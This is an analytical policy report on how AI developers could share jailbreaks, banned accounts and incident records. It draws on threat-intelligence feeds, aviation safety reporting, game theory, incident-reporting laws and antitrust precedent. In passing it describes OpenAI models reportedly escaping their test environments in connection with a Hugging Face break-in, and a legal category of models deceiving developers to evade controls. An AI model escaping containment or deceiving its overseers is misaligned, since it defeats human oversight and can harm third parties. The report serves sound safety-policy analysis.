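Two participants caused most of the recent swings in volume. It collapsed in 2022 because a federal partner that had shared about nine million indicators stopped participating. It recovered in 2024 because a cybersecurity platform joined and passed on its clients' data. That company supplied 89% of the public feed. An exchange among six AI developers would be at least as vulnerable, since losing the largest contributor could remove most of the data.

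The number of AIS participants fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. The inspector general has blamed poor outreach for years. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reported that finding from an earlier audit. AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or about $114,000 a year for each remaining participant.

The feed's quality was also poor in its busiest year. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing* (2022) covered 2019 and 2020, and the companies and agencies interviewed for it said that most indicators lacked the context they needed to act. A security team that receives only a network address can't tell whether it belongs to an attacker's server or to a shared service with thousands of innocent users. CISA also couldn't confirm its own count of the indicators.

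More recent evidence of quality is limited. For the 2025 report, the inspectors asked 135 participants for their views, and only ten replied. All ten were private companies that found the feed useful, but satisfied users may have been more willing to answer.

### Why threat lists rarely overlap

Even security companies that specialise in tracking attackers collect very different information about them. *A different cup of TI* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared the indicators sold by two leading vendors and found almost no overlap. Even for the 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to track, an average of only 2.5% to 4.0% of one vendor's indicators for a group also appeared in the other's feed. Indicators that appeared in both feeds reached the second about a month after the first, on average.

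*Reading the Tea leaves* (2019) also examined a broad range of public and commercial feeds and found significant limits on how defenders could use them. Most of the feeds shared no entries and had many false alarms, according to the summary in *Software Updates Strategies* (2022).

Biologists use the overlap between two catches of fish to estimate how many fish are in a lake, and the same method can show how much two threat lists miss. Suppose developers A and B each list 1,000 malicious accounts and have 30 in common. B has found 3% of A's accounts. If B is equally likely to find any malicious account, it has found about 3% of all of them, so there are about 33,000. Six developers with lists like these would together know about 17% of the accounts, so pooling everything would give each between five and six times as many as it had found alone.

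Private set intersection would give A and B only the 30 accounts that both already had. A rule that reveals an account only when three of the six developers list it would reveal even fewer, about 17 of 33,000. When lists barely overlap, the most valuable entries are those that only one company holds, which the privacy tools are designed to hide.

The estimate depends on the lists being accurate and on both companies having looked in the same places. False entries rarely match, so they make the overlap seem smaller than it is. Distillers who deliberately split their accounts among providers also reduce the overlap. Payment details might overlap more than network addresses, because a reseller can't replace them as easily. Developers could test this with a private comparison that reveals only the number of matches.

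Some public feeds are quick. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that collects warnings from social media and compares them with six public feeds. Of the 1,126 indicators and software flaws that both the system and the feeds found, the system found 18.7% first. The feeds were at least as quick for the rest. A month's delay would still make most shared accounts useless to AI developers.

Security researchers have also found a way to trace where shared data goes. In *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) put uniquely marked network addresses into files, submitted the files to security companies and watched for the addresses to resurface. AI developers could similarly add a different invented email address to each member's copy of a list. A sales message sent to one of those addresses would reveal which member's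 copy the address came from.

### Airlines and near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had narrowly escaped the same accident six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports. The resulting system, ASRS, works like this:

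1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member describes what happened. The form has a strip for the person's name and contact details.
2. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the person with questions.
3. NASA sends the strip back, which gives the person proof of having reported and leaves NASA with no record of the name.
4. The analysts remove other identifying details. They alert the FAA or others to urgent hazards, and add reports to a public database.

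The strip is valuable because the FAA will waive the penalty for a violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been accidental, and the FAA must not have found the person in violation in the previous five years. Crimes and accidents don't qualify. The FAA can still investigate using evidence from other sources and record a violation.

ASRS has collected about two million reports, which are valuable for showing how mistakes happen but can't show how often. If reports of a certain error double, the error may have become more common, or people may have become more willing to admit it. Pilots also have the most reason to report an error when they think the FAA already knows about it.

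ASIAS fills part of this gap with data that aircraft record automatically. The FAA and the industry launched it in 2007 with a few airlines, manufacturers and other participants, according to FAA (2021). By September 2020 it had data from 41 airlines, which by the FAA's count flew 99% of US air carrier operations. MITRE holds the airlines' confidential records and removes identifying details, as FAA's *Aviation Safety Information Analysis & Sharing* explains. A board of government and industry representatives decides how MITRE may use the records.

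An airline can compare its own record with the aggregate for all participants, on measures such as cockpit warnings that the plane is too close to the ground, according to *Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS)*. The comparison helps show whether a problem is specific to the airline, which it can't tell from its own data alone. Suppose an airline gets eight such warnings per 10,000 landings at one airport. If the average there is three, the airline should probably look at its own training or procedures. If the average is also eight, the approach route may be at fault, and the FAA can redesign it.

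ASIAS does not rank airlines. A ranking would let the safest airline use the results in its advertising and would penalise the airlines that recorded problems most thoroughly, so airlines would have a reason to withhold data. The drawback is that passengers can't use ASIAS to choose a safer airline, and the FAA can't use it to identify the worst one.

The number of lives ASIAS has saved is hard to measure because fatal airline crashes in the United States were already very rare when it began. The program's clearest weakness has been acting on its data. Around 2020, the FAA still had no robust process for deciding which analyses to run first, and its safety inspectors couldn't see the national trends.

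A collision near Washington in January 2025 showed how serious such a gap can be. An army helicopter and an airliner approaching Reagan National Airport hit each other, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found records of 85 occasions since October 2021 when a helicopter and an airliner had come dangerously close there, but nobody had acted effectively on those warnings. AI developers that pooled records of their near misses would need to give someone the job of looking for patterns and the authority to demand a response.

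### How well the comparison holds for AI

When a thief uses a stolen card, the owner disputes the payment and the bank has a confirmed loss. Crash investigators usually agree on a cause. But to identify misuse of an AI model, the developer often has to judge what someone intended, and it may never learn whether it was right. This makes it harder to tell whether a shared warning was accurate, or to train a shared detector on reliable labels, as Swift and Project Aurora could with their artificial data.

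But much of what banks share is also only suspicion. Of the 17,384 reports that mentioned section 314(b) in 2020, about 85% concerned possible money laundering, and the most common reason given in those was doubt about where the money came from. Banks treat a warning as a reason to investigate, and AI developers could do the same, though the results probably wouldn't prove much. COSMIC's count of closed accounts, like Lantern's, measures what companies did with the warnings, not whether the warnings were right.

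Developers could start with the few signals that others can confirm. If a card owner disputes the charge for an AI subscription, the developer knows the payment was fraudulent, even if it can't judge the prompts. It could warn other developers about the accounts linked to that payment. The warning would cover only part of the misuse, but recipients would have much less reason to doubt it.

The small number of AI developers is a bigger obstacle to copying aviation. A report to ASRS could come from any of hundreds of thousands of people, so removing the name and flight details usually hides who wrote it. The Frontier Model Forum has only six members, so the details of an incident could identify the company even with its name removed, and an ASIAS-style average would do little to hide each developer's figure.

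COSMIC may be a better model for such a small group. It also began with six large competitors, and it works without hiding which bank is involved. It relies on a law that defines what banks may share, thresholds for sharing it, and a regulator that runs the platform and can punish misuse. AI developers have a voluntary agreement with no public enforcement mechanism, so their pool would lack the features that make COSMIC trustworthy.

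People who misuse AI also adapt to what is published, whereas most hazards that airlines study, such as mountains, don't. A public database like NASA's would therefore be a poor place for working jailbreaks or detection rules. It would suit lessons from incidents that stay useful for longer, such as how a model got out of its test environment, once the developer had fixed the weakness.

ASRS's rules would have covered only part of what happened at Hugging Face. The break-in harmed another company, so it would have counted as an accident, and OpenAI would have had no protection for reporting it. The earlier signs that OpenAI's models were escaping their test environments are closer to the near misses ASRS was built for. An engineer who noticed these signs could have reported them without fear of a penalty, and other developers could have checked their own tests before July.

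That protection would be hard to reproduce for AI developers. The FAA can promise to waive penalties because it is the agency that imposes them. An AI developer that reports a near miss may have to worry about several federal agencies, 50 state attorneys general and private lawsuits, and no single body could protect it from all of them.

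## Why developers withhold, and rules that reward contribution

Developers have reasons to withhold records besides the risk of prosecution and lawsuits. A developer that shares a record does the work and takes the risk itself, while most of the benefit goes to its competitors. So it can want a shared pool to exist but prefer to keep its own data out.

### What sharing costs the developer that does it

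One risk of disclosing incidents is damage to a developer's reputation, since the first company to publish its failures may look like the least safe one. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) point out in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* that developers have a reason to hide incidents in their own systems, especially if they can't trust competitors to disclose theirs.

Companies also fear legal trouble. Michael Daniel runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which competing security companies exchange data. In his written testimony to Congress, *Homeland Cybersecurity* (2021), he said that many private organisations worry about regulatory action if they share. AI developers also worry about antitrust law.

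The recipient may also leak what it receives. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes a January 2003 dispute between the security company NGSS and CERT, a government-sponsored centre that collected reports of software flaws. NGSS stopped working with CERT, claiming that CERT had passed NGSS's findings to outsiders, including potential competitors.

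Even if nothing leaks, a lab that shares data helps its rivals. A lab that spends weeks finding a jailbreak and then shares it saves its rivals the same work, and if its own model was the only one that resisted the jailbreak, it also loses a selling point. Sharing an evaluation result can hurt the lab more, because competitors learn what an unreleased model can do.

Daniel (2025) argues in *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge* that companies overestimate these losses, because their advantage comes mainly from analysing data and acting on it, not from having it. He has an interest in persuading them, but the argument is plausible for lists of malicious accounts, which every developer has to investigate anyway. It is weaker for information about capabilities, because just knowing that something is possible can help a rival.

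### Four labs and a monthly exchange

Suppose four labs can each share their new jailbreaks once a month. Sharing costs a lab 3 and gives each of the other labs a benefit of 2. If all four share, each receives 6 and pays 3, for a net gain of 3. If nobody shares, they all get 0. Lab A's result depends on what the others do:

| Other labs that share | Lab A's result if it shares | Lab A's result if it withholds |
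|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |

Lab A does better by 3 if it withholds, whatever the others do. The other labs face the same choice, so all four withhold and get 0, although each could have had 3 if all had contributed.

Repeating the exchange can change this, if the labs permanently exclude anyone who withholds. Lab A would then get 6 in the month it withheld and nothing afterwards. How it weighs that against continued sharing depends on its discount factor, δ, which is the value it puts on a gain next month relative to the same gain now. Sharing every month is worth

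3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

This is at least 6 when δ is at least one half.

Few companies would value next month's income at half of this month's. But δ also depends on the chance that the exchange will still exist next month and that the lab will still need it. A lab that expects to pull far ahead of the others, or expects the exchange to collapse, may have a much lower δ than the one it uses in financial planning.

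Exclusion also weakens the group that remains. If three labs keep sharing, each gains only 1, while any one of them could get 4 by withholding, so δ must then be at least three quarters. If they exclude another lab, the last two lose 1 each by sharing and will stop. The labs would therefore be tempted to forgive the first offender, and a lab that expects forgiveness has less reason to share.

### When nobody can see who is withholding

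The calculation so far assumes that everyone notices when a lab withholds. In practice, a lab that reports no new jailbreaks may be hiding them or may have found none. If the others notice withholding with probability q in any month, sharing benefits a lab only when δ is at least 1 / (1 + q).

| Chance of noticing in a given month | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
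| 25% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.91 |
| 0% | Sharing never pays |

False accusations raise the discount factor needed. If the labs catch half of all withholding but also wrongly expel an honest lab one month in ten, it rises from 0.67 to about 0.77, because honest labs can no longer count on staying in the pool.

Tools that hide each lab's data also hide what it has left out. In the earlier example of private set intersection, two honest lists of 1,000 accounts had 30 entries in common. A lab that replaced half its list with invented addresses would still produce about 15 matches, and the other lab wouldn't know how many to expect. With secure computation, a lab that entered 0 jailbreaks instead of 120 would change the published total from 465 to 345, which looks just as believable. Even protocols that withstand malicious participants can't prevent a lab from entering false data.

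But the same tools make labs more willing to share by lowering the cost of sharing. If a tool cut the cost in the example from 3 to 1, the labs could cooperate at least as easily as in a fully open exchange, provided they still noticed withholding at least one month in five. Below that rate, they would be better off with the open exchange. Random audits would therefore be useful even if they missed most withholding.

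### Whether sharing replaces security work or encourages it

A lab that receives good warnings might spend less on finding threats itself. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models this with two firms that choose how much to spend on protecting their data. When a firm shares information, part of its spending also protects the other firm.

In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of shared work improves a firm's safety as much as a dollar of its own spending. Suppose two firms would each spend $100 alone, and each shares half of its work with the other. Each then spends about $67 and receives about $33 worth of help, so both are as safe as before at two-thirds of the cost.

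In other versions, safety itself changes. Suppose a breach would cost a firm 100, and the chance of one is

1 / ((own spending + 1) × (shared work received + 1))

Without help, the firm minimises its total cost by spending 9, which leaves a 10% chance of a breach. If it receives shared work worth 3, it spends only 4, and the chance falls to 5%. With a different formula, Gordon and colleagues found that sharing made a firm slightly less safe, because it cut its spending from 1.70 to 1.56 and the chance of a breach rose from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm was still better off overall, because it saved more than the added risk was expected to cost.

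These gains depend on someone enforcing the agreement. If the first firm in the $100 example stops sharing while the second continues, the second has to go back to spending $100. Half of that work reaches the first firm, which can cut its own spending from $67 to $50. Each firm does better by sharing less, so when both choose freely, the only stable outcome is that neither shares anything.

Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member for the other members' actual losses and paying it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses those members would be expected to suffer if everyone behaved ideally. A lab that withheld a warning would then pay for the damage. In theory, the charges and subsidies balance out on average when everyone cooperates. But someone would have to verify the losses, and a lab could exaggerate its own to increase a rival's bill. It would also be hard to estimate the loss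 from a jailbreak that produced dangerous instructions nobody had used yet.

Gal-Or and Ghose reached nearly the opposite conclusion about spending. In their model, two firms sell competing products, and when one shares or invests more, the other has a reason to do the same. Customers buy more from both firms when they see them cooperating on security, and this greater confidence lets both charge higher prices. Sharing can therefore be more attractive in a highly competitive market, where firms most want to escape price cuts. Larger firms also share more, because they gain more from any increase in demand.

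The results differ mainly because Gordon and colleagues looked at costs, whereas Gal-Or and Ghose added customers' reactions. If customers don't react positively, sharing falls to zero in the second model too. Gal-Or and Ghose also assume that the risk of leaks eventually outweighs the benefits, so the firms in their model never share everything.

Neither model was built for AI developers, but the first seems to fit jailbreaks better. A lab that receives a working jailbreak from a rival doesn't need to pay its own staff to find it, and customers will probably never hear that the two labs shared it. The second model may fit serious incidents better, because a disaster at one company could make customers distrust all of them. If so, labs might share enough to prevent an industry-wide scandal but still free-ride on each other's routine security work.

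### When knowing a rival's capability raises the risk

Sharing evaluation results also affects how carefully competitors behave. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a dangerous technology, such as advanced AI. Each state starts with some capability and decides how much to give up for safety. Giving up more lowers the chance of disaster if that state wins, but also lowers its chance of winning.

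The effect of revealing each side's capability depends on the gap between them. If one is far ahead, both have less reason to rush, since the leader is fairly secure and the other has little hope of catching up. If they are nearly level, each cuts back on safety to get ahead.

Whether openness raises or lowers the risk depends on how decisive a small lead is. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a lead of half a point gives a 62% chance of winning when decisiveness is set at 1, and a 99% chance when it is set at 10. They found that public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness was high. In less decisive races, openness reduced the risk on average.

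Openness helps more clearly when companies can respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more capable firm gets too far ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. When that risk is high enough, even selfish firms may hold back, because each knows the other will respond if it speeds up.

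Secrecy weakens that restraint. If a firm can hide new capabilities for six months before deploying them, it can build up six months' progress before its rival reacts. A longer delay makes breaking the agreement more tempting. This is a reason to tell competitors about internal models as well as released ones, though Fudenberg and Koh also found that when the risk of disaster is low, firms race however much they know.

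In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. As the title indicates, falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe option. A game is very different from a decision by a company's board, but the result suggests that a developer could act less safely if it learned that a rival was ahead.

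*The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. AI developers could more safely start by sharing only whether a model has crossed an agreed danger threshold and which safeguards worked.

### The Cyber Threat Alliance

The Cyber Threat Alliance has dealt with free-riding among direct competitors for years. It began informally in 2014, became a non-profit in 2017 and had 32 member companies by early 2021. Palo Alto Networks' *We Can’t Do It Alone* explains that every member must meet a minimum sharing requirement and can't pay to avoid it.

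An algorithm scores each submission and rewards members for sharing quickly and adding context, such as the technique an attacker used. Each submission carries the member's name, so sending bad data damages that member's reputation. These details come from CyberScoop's *Trust us, information sharing can work. Here’s how we’re doing it*, an article by the Alliance's chief analytic officer. At the time, members shared more than 3.5 million threat indicators a month.

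Members also share their research reports with one another, usually 24 to 72 hours before publication, so that everyone can prepare defences. They had shared more than 215 reports this way when the article appeared. According to the article, members keep the reports private and don't try to publish first. AI developers could do the same with papers on new jailbreaks.

The Alliance's success is hard to judge from outside, because its own staff and members wrote these accounts. The Alliance also has an advantage that AI developers lack, because security companies sell protection and other members' warnings directly improve their products. AI developers mostly sell capability, and stricter safeguards can make their products less convenient.

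### How members could game the rules

A minimum contribution makes withholding visible, but it doesn't make the data useful. Suppose a lab in the earlier example spends 0.5 on rewording an old jailbreak a thousand times. It fills its quota and still receives 6 from the others, for a gain of 5.5, compared with 3 for an honest lab. Every rule creates an opening of this kind:

| Rule | How a member could game it | Possible countermeasure |
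|---|---|---|
| Minimum contribution | Send old, copied or reworded entries | Count only entries that are new to the group and that someone has tested |
| Quality scores | Write submissions to suit the formula, or trade high ratings with a friendly member | Keep part of the formula secret and check random entries by hand |
| Better access for bigger contributors | Contribute heavily once, download everything and stop | Base access on several recent months and release data gradually |
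| Anonymous submission | Send false reports, perhaps about a rival | Have an intermediary verify the sender and hide its name from members |
| Immunity for those who report | Report only when exposure looks likely | Set a short deadline and exclude deliberate violations |

Rewarding originality alone would backfire, because members could earn credit by submitting invented email addresses, which are always new to the group. Jailbreaks are easier to score, since a neutral tester could run each one against the members' models and give credit only if it worked. The tester would learn which models were weak, so members would have to trust it with that information. There is no such test for suspicious accounts, so a scheme might have to rely on later evidence, such as a disputed payment, to decide whether a report deserves credit.

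The US government's feed of threat indicators uses a looser system. According to CISA's *AIS Scoring Framework Used for Indicator Enrichment*, organisations can assign a confidence score to their own data before submitting it, and recipients should ignore the submitter's reputation when they apply the framework. An unknown company's warning therefore gets the same treatment as any other, but so does a warning from a company with a record of bad data.

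A data pool can let contributors set access rules instead of basing access on how much each company contributes. On ThreatExchange, a platform run by Facebook, contributors can choose who sees their data and how recipients may use it, according to Facebook's *ThreatExchange FAQ*. An AI developer could use such controls to send a jailbreak only to companies whose models share the weakness. But if every member restricts its best data to a few companies, the common pool will contain little of value.

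Strict quotas would also shut out start-ups, which have little to report. Members could base quotas on company size, or let small companies contribute in other ways, such as testing submissions.

Anonymity conflicts with the Alliance's practice of naming submitters. Avin and colleagues propose letting developers disclose incidents anonymously to a trusted third party. The third party could confirm that a company had met its quota without revealing which reports the company had sent. Members could no longer judge a report by its source, though in a small group they could often guess who sent it.

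Immunity would also go too far if it protected the underlying conduct, because a company could then escape the consequences of recklessness by reporting it. A narrower rule would bar prosecutors and litigants from using the report as evidence but let them prove the same facts from other sources.

### Laws that require reports

A legal duty to report changes developers' incentives by adding a penalty for withholding. If withholding saves a lab 3 units and the authorities discover one case in ten, the penalty has to exceed 30 units to make reporting the better choice. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents.

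| Law | Status | Deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
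| Article 55 of the EU's AI Act | Applies since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's voluntary code of practice turns "without undue delay" into deadlines for a first report. Companies that sign it must report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and most other serious harm within 15.

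The American fines are small for the companies they cover. SB 53's penalties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company that expected a report to lose it a major customer might risk the fine, although being caught hiding an incident would probably damage its reputation further. The EU's 3% fine is a much stronger deterrent.

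All these duties require developers to report to governments, not competitors. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the EU's AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets. These protections make companies more willing to be candid, but another developer with the same weakness may not hear about it in time.

The definitions also leave gaps. Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is when a model deceives its developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it in California would probably have depended on whether its models' behaviour fit the fourth kind.

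### The worst news

Mandatory reporting can discourage voluntary sharing if the two systems aren't kept separate. Suppose an engineer describes an odd result to other developers on 1 March, and the company realises on 20 March that it was a reportable incident. A regulator could argue that the company had discovered it on 1 March and missed the 15-day deadline. The company's lawyers would have good reason to stop engineers from sharing anything that hadn't been fully investigated. This is why the Frontier Model Forum warns against sharing schemes that trigger reporting duties. It also says vague definitions lead companies to report different things, which makes the results hard to compare.

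However, a purely voluntary scheme will tend to miss the incidents that matter most. In the four-lab example, a lab with a discount factor of 0.7 would lose future gains worth 7 if the others excluded it. It will therefore share an ordinary jailbreak if doing so means a loss of 3. But it will keep quiet about an incident that could bring lawsuits and a loss of 12, even if the others are certain to find out and exclude it. The pool would fill up with incidents that labs lose little by sharing, and members might wrongly conclude that serious ones were rare.

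A law could require reports of those serious incidents while protecting informal exchanges about everything else. It could specify that a message to other developers doesn't start the reporting period, as long as the company reports promptly once it recognises what happened. It would also need to stop companies from labelling serious incidents as near misses and leaving them in the voluntary channel indefinitely. A regulator could check for this if it had the power to inspect a sample of the near misses, but the more it inspected, the less candid engineers would be.

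## Antitrust and privacy law

A developer that wants to share data may still be unsure whether it legally can. Antitrust law limits what competitors may tell each other, and privacy law limits what they may pass on about their users. Data that is safe to share under one may be risky under the other. For example, competitors that exchange release dates could end up competing less, even though the dates contain no personal data. Users' prompts may be the most private data a developer holds, but sharing them wouldn't reduce competition.

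### When exchanging information restrains trade

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that courts usually apply one of two tests. They treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up a market, as illegal per se, meaning that they accept no justification. They judge most others by the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition.

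Under the rule of reason, the party suing must first show harm. The companies must then show a benefit, and they can still lose if a less harmful arrangement would have achieved it. A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times its damages.

Courts generally apply the rule of reason to competitors that exchange information without agreeing on prices. Three cases show what they look for:

| Case | What the companies shared | How current and detailed it was | How concentrated the market was |
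|---|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Container Corp.* (Supreme Court, 1969) | Prices of cardboard boxes | The latest price charged or quoted to a named customer | 18 companies shipped about 90% of the boxes made in the south-eastern US |
| *United States v. United States Gypsum* (Supreme Court, 1978) | Prices of plasterboard | Current prices offered to particular customers, checked by phone | Eight companies had about 94% of national sales |
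| *Todd v. Exxon* (federal appeals court, 2001) | Salaries of managers and technical staff | Current pay and future budgets, allegedly broken down to groups of as few as three companies | 14 oil companies allegedly employed 80 to 90% of the relevant workers |

Each box maker in *Container* told competitors its latest price on request and expected the same in return. They hadn't agreed on what to charge, but the Supreme Court still found a violation because the exchanges kept prices within a narrow range. A seller that knows its rival quoted $100 can win the order at $99, but it might have offered $90 if it hadn't known.

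In *Gypsum*, the Supreme Court said that exchanges of information among competitors don't always harm competition and can increase it. It told judges to consider the structure of the industry and the nature of the information, and warned that current prices were the most dangerous information to share. The appeals court in *Todd* also asked whether the public could see the data and whether the companies met to discuss it. It let the case against the oil companies go ahead without deciding whether they had broken the law.

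A few companies make the most advanced AI models, so a court would probably consider their market concentrated. The legality of a data exchange between them would then depend mainly on what they shared.

Good intentions wouldn't be enough to make an exchange of information legal. The plasterboard makers said they had checked one another's prices to comply with a different law, which allowed a discount to one customer if it matched a competitor's offer. The Court refused to exempt them for that reason. In a 1925 case, however, it had allowed cement makers to protect themselves from fraud by telling each other about building contractors who ordered more cement than a job needed in order to get the surplus at an old, lower price. AI developers that warn each other about resellers using stolen cards are in a similar position.

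### A jailbreak, a banned account, a score and a date

No court seems to have ruled on any of the exchanges in this table, so the risk levels are estimates based on the older cases.

| What one developer tells another | What the recipient could do with it commercially | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that works on both companies' models | Improve its own safeguards, or tell customers about the rival's weakness | Low |
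| A list of banned accounts | Refuse the same people, or learn who the rival's customers were | Low if each company decides for itself, high if they agree to refuse everyone on the list |
| A capability score for an unreleased model | Judge how soon it has to respond | Moderate, and lower if the developers share only whether the model crossed a danger threshold |
| A planned release date | Put off its own launch | High |

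Sharing a jailbreak reveals little about a developer's prices or plans, and the recipient can improve its product by fixing the flaw. Courts weigh such benefits to competition under the rule of reason. A developer doesn't have to argue that safety is more important than competition if it can show that customers get a more secure product.

The list of banned accounts is riskier because it concerns customers. Competitors may generally exchange facts about a customer's reliability as long as each decides independently what to do. In 2011, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit against finance companies that had shared information about a struggling retailer's credit, because the plaintiff hadn't plausibly alleged an agreement to refuse the retailer credit. If AI developers agreed that a ban by one meant a ban by all, they would be closer to a boycott. They could reduce that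 risk by requiring, as Lantern does, that each company find a breach of its own rules before acting.

A capability score reveals the quality of a future product, though not its price. A developer that learns its rival's next model is weak can spend less on its own. Sharing release dates is worse because it can help rivals delay their launches together. Suppose two developers could each launch in March but would rather wait until June. Each will probably launch in March if it fears that the other will. If they tell each other that they are planning for June, both can wait, and customers get the new models three months late even though the developers never formally agreed to delay.

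Safety staff may need some of this information. For example, a tester scheduling work on an unreleased model needs to know roughly when it will be ready. The developer could give the date to a government or independent tester under a confidentiality agreement and keep it from competitors.

### Data that passes through a third party

Using an intermediary doesn't make an illegal exchange legal. The oil companies in *Todd* had a consulting firm compile their salary data, and the court still let the case proceed. Two more recent cases went further, because the companies had even less direct contact.

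Agri Stats collected data from meat processors and sent them detailed reports comparing their prices, costs and output. The US Department of Justice (DOJ) sued it in 2023. According to the DOJ, the participating processors accounted for more than 90% of US broiler chicken sales and could work out which competitors supposedly anonymous figures belonged to. Six AI developers would find this easier than dozens of processors because, as in the earlier examples, a developer that subtracted its own figure from a total would be left with the combined figure for only five others.

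RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice sued the company in 2024, alleging that the software drew on private data from competing landlords. A landlord could benefit from a rival's data without seeing it, because the data shaped the recommendation. In a proposed settlement in November 2025, RealPage agreed to train its models on private data only if the data was at least 12 months old, and to stop using competitors' private data when calculating rents.

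These cases suggest that cryptography wouldn't make a harmful exchange legal either, because a court would consider what the companies learned from it. Secure computation can hide every input and still produce a result that helps companies coordinate. If developers used it to compute the average planned price of their next models, none would see another's price, but each would know whether its own was below average.

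Cryptography can still limit how much commercially useful information reaches a competitor. Two developers that compare banned accounts by private set intersection learn only which accounts are on both lists, whereas swapping the full lists would also reveal hundreds of each other's former customers. The same tools could create a legal risk for companies that don't use them, because a plaintiff could argue that swapping full lists was needlessly harmful if a private comparison would have been enough.

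Developers could share technical warnings immediately and delay anything that describes their business. Delay makes sharing safer mainly when the data concerns prices or plans, and being recent doesn't make a jailbreak report a price signal. Waiting 12 months, as RealPage must, would make most warnings about accounts and jailbreaks useless.

In 2023, US antitrust agencies withdrew guidelines that set numerical limits for surveys. The guidelines were written for health care, but other industries also relied on them. Under them, companies were generally safe if a third party ran the survey, the data was more than three months old, at least five companies contributed to each statistic and none accounted for more than 25% of it. The earlier jailbreak example, with counts of 120, 45 and 300, would have failed two of these tests, because only three labs contributed and one supplied 65% of the total.

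### Official guidance since 2014

Companies were once just as nervous about sharing warnings of cyberattacks. In April 2014 the DOJ and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, reassured them in a joint statement that antitrust law shouldn't be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, according to Just Security. The agencies reasoned that the details of an attack are usually technical and very different from prices or business plans.

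Later that year the DOJ applied this to a real proposal. The security company CyberPoint wanted to run TruSTAR, a platform on which companies could anonymously share reports of attacks, and asked for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge a plan. The DOJ replied in October that it did not intend to challenge TruSTAR, partly because members wouldn't be exchanging prices or other sensitive commercial information. This is probably the closest official precedent for a pool of jailbreaks. But a letter covers only the plan described in it, and the department can change its mind.

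Congress then passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts private companies from antitrust law when they exchange certain cybersecurity information for cybersecurity purposes. The act lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 and is now in force under a stopgap extension that expires on 11 December 2026.

Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the Act already covers some sharing between AI developers. The Act should protect a warning about stolen login details or a flaw that exposes a model's weights. It defines a threat as something that could harm an information system or the data in it. A jailbreak that makes an AI agent leak a customer's files would probably qualify, but one that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison may not, because it doesn't harm a system or its data. The Act also excludes conduct that only breaches consumer terms of service.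 Adversarial distillation could still be covered because it often also involves stolen cards and false identities, but a company's lawyers would have to judge each case.

In December 2024 the DOJ and the FTC withdrew their *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, published in 2000. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, dissented. The guidelines explained how the agencies would analyse a collaboration, which gave lawyers something to rely on. They wouldn't have settled the question for leading developers, though, because their general safe zone covered only collaborations with a combined market share of 20% or less.

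In February 2026 the agencies asked for public comments on a replacement, according to a submission from the Mercatus Center. In April the White House promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, but by August the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security. Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the DOJ's antitrust division, had given companies mixed signals that spring. He wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" but did not want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

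Developers can ask for individual advice, but Just Security reports that business review letters and FTC advisory opinions often take months. A reseller can move to new accounts within days. Developers would therefore have to seek advice on a standing system, as CyberPoint did, rather than on each warning.

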